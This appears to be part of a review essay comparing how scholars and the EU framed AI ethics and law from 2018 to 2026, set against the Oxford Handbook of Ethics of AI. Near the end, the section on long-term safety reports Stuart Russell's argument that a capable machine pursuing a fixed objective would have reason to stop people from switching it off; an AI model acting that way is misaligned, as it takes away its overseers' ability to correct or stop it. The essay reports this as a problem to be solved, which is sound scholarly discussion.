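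Pasquale's second wave also raises the question of why the hospital's radiologist only glanced at the scan. If the hospital had bought the program to employ fewer radiologists, a more accurate program would solve only part of the problem. Under his rule that AI should complement professionals, the hospital would have to justify its staffing as well as the software.

### Objections to the human rights answer

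Critics of human rights as a basis for governing AI call them too Western, too individualistic and too abstract. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha discusses these criticisms in *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2020) and thinks defenders can answer them.

The charge of Western bias is partly fair to Yeung and colleagues, whose main example is a European treaty that 47 countries had ratified when they wrote. They reply that the Americas and Africa have their own human rights agreements, which share the same commitment to dignity. Governments outside the West have also signed many of these agreements, and people there invoke them against those governments. This doesn't prove that everyone interprets the rights the same way, but a rival list of ethical principles would have the same problem and would usually have fewer signatories.

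Individualism is a worry because some harms fall on a whole society. If hospitals rely on screening programs for twenty years, too few radiologists may be left who can read a difficult scan unaided, yet no single patient could claim that their rights were violated. Human rights law does allow for collective interests, since states may limit many rights to protect public health or safety, and the African Charter recognizes rights of peoples as well as of individuals. But letting states limit a right to protect a collective interest doesn't give anyone a claim when that interest suffers. Yeung and colleagues admit that human rights don't cover every value that AI affects, and this seems to be one of the gaps.

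The most practical problem is that human rights are abstract. A programmer can't do much with an instruction to respect human dignity. Court rulings make the rights more specific, and Yeung and colleagues expect that engineers could build some of them, such as privacy and the right to contest a decision, into software. They expect freedom of expression to be "fiendishly difficult". According to C4eJournal's summary, Smuha concludes that human rights will fall short unless governments clarify how these rights apply to AI, strengthen enforcement and, where appropriate, pass more concrete rules.

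### Dubber's prediction and the EU AI Act

The European Union has since passed such rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. Its origins bear on the editors' question about how ethics can inform law. Thomas Burri, an international lawyer, shows in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that ethical frameworks for AI directly influenced the Commission's proposal, while international law was largely sidelined. Ethics therefore helped shape the legislation, but not through international human rights law, the route Yeung and colleagues had recommended.

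Dubber's prediction was partly right. The Commission wrote its proposal before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the text barely covered models that people can use for almost any task. This first draft was therefore outdated before it took effect, but legislators were able to add rules for these models during negotiations.

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its obligations for general-purpose models since August 2025. One ban covers using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. Pasquale's second wave calls for this sort of limit, and better technology won't make it obsolete.

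Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would include many cancer-screening programs, were due a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which has pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028, according to the AI research website AIhub. The EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims.

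These delays are better evidence for Dubber's doubt that rules are easy to apply than for his claim that they go out of date. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, much as Yeung and colleagues proposed. These duties make as much sense for a screening program now as they did in 2021. A major reason for the postponement was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. Dubber's alternative has not clearly done better, since accountability norms have receded while companies deploy AI agents faster, according to the AIhub article.

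In the meantime, a European patient whose tumour was missed can turn to negligence law, existing medical device rules and product liability law, which the EU revised in 2024 to cover software. Much of this law is older than the technology but applies to it because the wording is general.

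## How other framings of 2018–2020 differed

While Dubber, Pasquale and Das were putting their handbook together, many others were also trying to describe AI ethics. Their accounts fall into roughly five groups. Four questions help compare them with the editors' account: what AI ethics is for, who should do it, what role law should play, and which AI matters most.

The editors' answers are looser than those of the other groups. In the *Editors' Preface*, they say they hope to move the conversation "from the superficial to the fundamental", but they don't rank some kinds of AI above others.

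| Framing | What is AI ethics for? | Who should do it? | What is law's role? | Which AI matters most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The editors | Broadening a conversation | Scholars from many disciplines | One kind of normative analysis among several | No ranking |
| Shared principles | Giving developers and governments common values | Expert committees, with public consultation | A minimum that ethics should exceed | Systems in use or close to it |
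| Applied philosophy | Working out what is right where nobody yet knows | Mainly philosophers | One possible policy response | Everything from data analysis to superintelligence |
| Law before ethics | Guiding conduct where law is not needed | Legislatures on essential matters | Binding limits on powerful companies | Systems that affect basic rights |
| Criticism of corporate power | Questioning business interests as well as designs | Critics outside the industry, and the public | Enforcement that voluntary codes lack | Commercial systems and their hidden costs |
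| Long-term safety and governance | Keeping very capable AI under control | AI researchers and social scientists | One tool of national and international governance | Future systems that outperform people |

### Shared principles

The most common approach was to look for a list of values that everyone could accept. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six lists published by other bodies and concluded that five principles covered all 47 on those lists. Four come from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. The fifth, explicability, means that people can find out how a system works and who is responsible for it. They added it because a small part of humanity designs technology that affects nearly everyone else, and most people can't see how it works. A patient who doesn't know how a program reached its result can hardly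 judge whether it treated her justly.

Floridi and colleagues worry about too little use of AI as well as too much. They argue that fear or clumsy regulation could deprive society of AI's benefits, much as a public backlash held back genetically modified crops. They therefore present ethics partly as a way for organizations to find socially acceptable opportunities and avoid expensive mistakes. The Handbook's editors make no such case for adopting AI.

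Floridi and colleagues hold that complying with the law is necessary but far from sufficient, just as playing by the rules is not enough to win a game. Their 20 recommendations still include a good deal of law. They want a European agency to supervise AI much as the European Medicines Agency supervises drugs, and they suggest compulsory liability insurance for some products. But they also support self-regulatory codes and special zones where governments relax the rules so companies can test AI. They would have officials check whether existing regulations are grounded well enough in ethics, which puts ethics before law, as the editors' questions also seem to do.

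The European Union took up a similar list. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent expert group to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The group published the guidelines in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust.

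Although lawfulness comes first, the group gave little guidance on it. The lawyer Julianne Hughes-Jennett notes in *New Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the guidelines concentrate on the ethical and robust parts. The group assumed that developers would obey existing law and mostly left it to its second task to consider whether that law was good enough. The guidelines also added no legal duties. cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI* explains that they are non-binding and address everyone from developers to end users. The Handbook's editors at least asked how ethics relates to legal limits.

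Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed AI ethics guidelines from around the world to see how much they agreed. They searched four websites that listed such documents, ran keyword searches on Google, and followed references from one document to the next. By 23 April 2019 they had 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Two researchers then tagged the text and grouped the tags into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six.

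The high counts are limited evidence of agreement because the categories are so wide. "Justice and fairness" covers terms as different as equality, accessibility and redress, so two documents can both count towards it even if one mentions only accessibility and the other only redress. Jobin and colleagues recognize this, and found that the documents differed over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. For example, larger and more varied datasets might make a system less biased, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

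The documents also came from a small part of the world. Twenty were American and 14 British, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own. The handbook's regional chapters cover more of the world.

### Why principles may not be enough

Even a precise list of ethical principles might have little effect. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, accepts that the lists for AI had come to resemble the principles of medical ethics, but argues that those principles depend on conditions that AI development lacks.

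Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and owe the patient special duties. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and a private company's main duties are to its shareholders. Scandals in medicine also led to new rules, including the Nuremberg Code of 1947 after Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Over time, hospitals have set up ethics committees and review boards that apply broad principles to particular cases. Medical boards can also take away a doctor's licence, and programmers usually don't need one.

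Mittelstadt adds that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" hide disagreements. People who sincerely accept the same word can want incompatible things from a system because their political beliefs differ, and they discover this only when someone has to build it. In his view, agreement on a list of principles is a compromise over wording, and the hard work still has to be done.

Drug companies also need to make money, so his comparison might seem too favourable to medicine. He replies that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. This is fair, but it suggests that even in medicine, principles depend heavily on law. He therefore proposes licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He thinks it odd that governments license doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to replace their judgment.

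Mittelstadt also wants to move attention from individual developers to the companies that employ them. This is a problem for Dubber's hope that professional duties would guide the builders of AI, because a conscientious developer may work for a company whose whole business is objectionable. Mittelstadt's focus on companies fits the preface better, since the editors wanted to examine investors and officials as well as engineers.

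### Applied philosophy

Philosophers were less interested in finding agreement. In his 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Vincent Müller counts something as a problem for AI ethics only if people do not readily know the right thing to do. Killing with AI is not an ethical problem in this sense, but the question of whether it is ever permissible is.

This test would exclude much of what the editors include. Suppose a company knows that it ought to tell hospitals about a fault in its software but keeps quiet to protect its sales. Nobody is puzzled about what the company should do, so by Müller's test the problem is not an ethical one, only a problem of getting the company to act. The editors ask who should put norms into practice and how, so they would include the case. Müller's test keeps philosophers working on questions they are good at, but it would be a poor guide to what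 matters most, since a great deal of harm comes from people who already know what they ought to do.

Müller calls AI ethics a very young field within applied ethics, a classification that the editors left open. He divides the field into questions about AI systems as objects, meaning tools people make and use, and questions about AI systems as subjects that might themselves have ethics. The tools raise issues such as privacy, manipulation, bias and employment. He ends with superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. He also wants to "deflate the non-issues" and compares some worries about technology to the old fear that trains were too fast for souls.

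He discusses policy issue by issue but has little confidence that it will work. He expects powerful organizations to resist anything that restricts them, so regulation may be ineffective. But he also thinks that people who work on ethics tend to underestimate how much existing law, such as product liability, already covers. This is a useful reminder that not every new system needs a new rule.

The philosopher S. Matthew Liao edited the collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the handbook's publisher also released in 2020. Its four parts deal with building ethics into machines, the near future of AI, the long-term impact of superintelligence, and consciousness and moral status. No part is devoted to law, another discipline or a region of the world. Liao's division is easier to follow than the handbook's because each part has a fairly definite set of questions, but readers learn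 much less from the collection about companies, courts and governments.

### Law before ethics

Paul Nemitz, a senior official at the European Commission, was mainly concerned with which problems a democracy may leave to ethics. In *Constitutional Democracy and Technology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argues that a few technology companies have gathered so much money, data and influence over public debate that voluntary commitments cannot restrain them. He concludes that legislatures should decide essential matters, meaning those that affect people's fundamental rights or are important to the state, while ethics can guide the rest.

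This clearly answers the editors' question about what separates ethics from law. A law has the authority of an elected parliament, and courts can enforce it even against a rich company. Nemitz also rejects the idea that law can't keep up with technology, citing the general wording of the EU's data protection regulation. His test still leaves room for argument, since nearly any use of AI on people could affect some right, and a parliament that followed it strictly would have a very large number of matters to decide.

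Ben Wagner is suspicious of the word "ethics". In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), he describes "ethics shopping", in which companies choose whichever values suit them and present these as an alternative to law. He would still take ethical commitments seriously under certain conditions, including regular participation by outsiders, independent oversight, and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. He also insists that ethics must not replace human rights. The EU guidelines partly meet these conditions, because the expert group consulted the public and treated existing law as binding. But they lack independent oversight, since nobody was responsible for checking whether companies that endorsed the guidelines followed them.

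Elettra Bietti's 2020 paper on "ethics bashing" is partly a reply to this mood. She defends moral philosophy as a way of examining reasons, which people need to judge both laws and companies. Someone who argues for a ban on facial recognition rather than a voluntary code is already making a moral argument. Bietti is right about this, and Nemitz needs such arguments too, if only to explain why fundamental rights deserve protection. But her defence doesn't answer his point about power, because a good argument alone won't stop a company that profits from ignoring it. The editors study ethics and law together, so their approach can accommodate both points, but they never say when ethics should give way to legislation.

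### Criticism of corporate power

Other critics focused more on the questions that rule-writers avoided than on whether rules were legal or ethical. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark examined prominent public statements on ethical AI. They found that the statements mostly treated ethics as a matter of better design, overseen by experts. The statements contained little criticism of the business behind a system or discussion of whether anyone should build it. Pasquale's second wave of critics raises the same complaint.

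In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) compared 22 major guidelines and recorded which of 22 issues each one covered. Privacy and fairness came up in 18 of them and accountability in 17. Only three covered protecting whistleblowers, two covered the hidden resources and labor behind AI, such as energy and badly paid workers who label data, and two explicitly addressed democratic control of AI. He observes that the most common issues are those for which engineers have found, or could find, technical fixes.

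His explanation for this is weaker. Drawing on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, he suggests that the guidelines reflect a male way of thinking, more concerned with rules and calculation than with care. Women made up 41.7% of the authors he could identify, but 31.3% when he excluded the four reports by AI Now, an institute led by women. Those reports also paid the most attention to AI's wider social effects, but AI Now was set up to study those effects, which explains the reports' content at least as well as their authors' sex does. Commercial interest is a simpler explanation for the general pattern, since a company can sell a fairer product more easily than it can stop selling a profitable one.

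Hagendorff also doubts that guidelines change people's behavior. He cites an experiment in which 63 students and 105 professional software developers considered ethical decisions. Those who had seen the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics answered no differently from those who hadn't. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and reading a code once is different from working where managers enforce it. Mittelstadt cites a review of the evidence, which found that codes do affect conduct when organizations make them part of their culture and enforce them.

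Hagendorff quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". Hagendorff's remedy combines legal frameworks and independent audits with virtue ethics, which aims to cultivate traits such as honesty and courage in the people who build AI. His appeal to virtue is close to Dubber's trust in good judgment and has the same weakness. If commercial pressure overrides written principles as easily as Hagendorff believes, it will often override good character too.

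### Long-term safety and governance

Some researchers thought the most important AI systems didn't exist yet. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in 2018. He asked how humanity could best manage the arrival of advanced AI, and divided the work into the technical possibilities, the politics of AI and the design of ideal institutions. He worried about governments using AI to entrench totalitarian rule, and about countries neglecting safety as they race one another. He treated law mainly as one way for states to restrain themselves and each other.

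In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell focuses on the machines. He argues that researchers have taken a dangerous approach to AI by building machines that pursue a fixed objective as well as they can. People are bad at stating everything they care about, so a very capable machine could achieve its objective at the expense of something they forgot to mention. It would also have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it couldn't achieve its objective while off.

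Russell proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are, and should learn about them from what people do. If a person reached for the off switch, such a machine would take this as evidence that it was about to do something unwanted, and so would have reason to let itself be switched off.

Russell's proposal addresses AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, or what is good. It makes ethics partly a task for engineers, which seems far from the editors' wish to look beyond computer science. But building Russell's machine would still require answering whose preferences count and what to do when they conflict, which are old questions in moral and political philosophy that Russell discusses at some length.

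No chapter title in the Oxford handbook names alignment or catastrophic risk, and the editors mention neither in the preface. Susan Schneider discusses the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human control, but her main topic is whether people could merge with AI. Powers and Ganascia discuss how hard it is to estimate the risks of AI. Titles are a rough guide to a book this long, but the lack of a dedicated chapter is striking because the handbook covers sentient machines and robot rights.

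The state of the field in 2020 doesn't explain the gap. Liao's collection includes a chapter on alignment for advanced machine learning, as well as contributions from Dafoe and Russell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists "Singularity and Value Alignment" among the main debates, alongside bias and opacity. The editors' broad notion of AI doesn't exclude the topic either, and Dafoe's questions about races between states would have suited their interest in law and policy.

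Many writers on AI ethics did regard such risks as a distraction. The 2019 version of Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* called the guidelines' silence about malevolent general AI and existential threats their most striking omission. In the published version, he thought the silence could be justified because the technology was "purely speculative", a judgment that has aged badly. The guidelines weren't entirely silent, though. Hagendorff's sample includes the Asilomar principles, which Floridi and colleagues cite for their warnings about self-improving AI, and OpenAI's charter, which is mainly about general AI. He also shared one of Dafoe's chief worries, that a race between countries would make safety precautions less likely.

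Despite such shared concerns, AI safety and AI ethics researchers have stayed largely separate. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed 6,442 papers from major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within one community or the other, and about 5% of the papers accounted for most of the links between them. Since the study covers technical conferences, it may miss cooperation among lawyers and philosophers.

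### How later collections divide the field

David Gunkel's *Handbook on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2024) is nearly as varied as the Oxford handbook, with chapters on Mary Shelley, religious faith, art and killer robots. Simon Chesterman's chapter, "From Ethics to Law", is about why, when and how to regulate AI, whereas most of the Oxford handbook's law chapters are about the use of AI in law. Gunkel also includes a chapter on the environment, a subject that Jobin and colleagues found in few of the early guidelines.

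Nathalie Smuha gives law still more room in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One part covers ethics and philosophy, another law and policy, and a third particular sectors. This is close to what Dubber, Pasquale and Das meant by studying ethics in the context of other norms, though they may not have influenced her. Smuha had worked on the EU guidelines and written about the limits of both ethics and human rights, and that would have been reason enough to combine the subjects.

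Sven Nyholm, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and John Zerilli organized *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) more by disagreement than by discipline or application. The book belongs to a series that pairs essays by philosophers on opposite sides of a question. The Oxford editors had asked for freestanding essays, so readers had to work out for themselves where the contributors disagreed.
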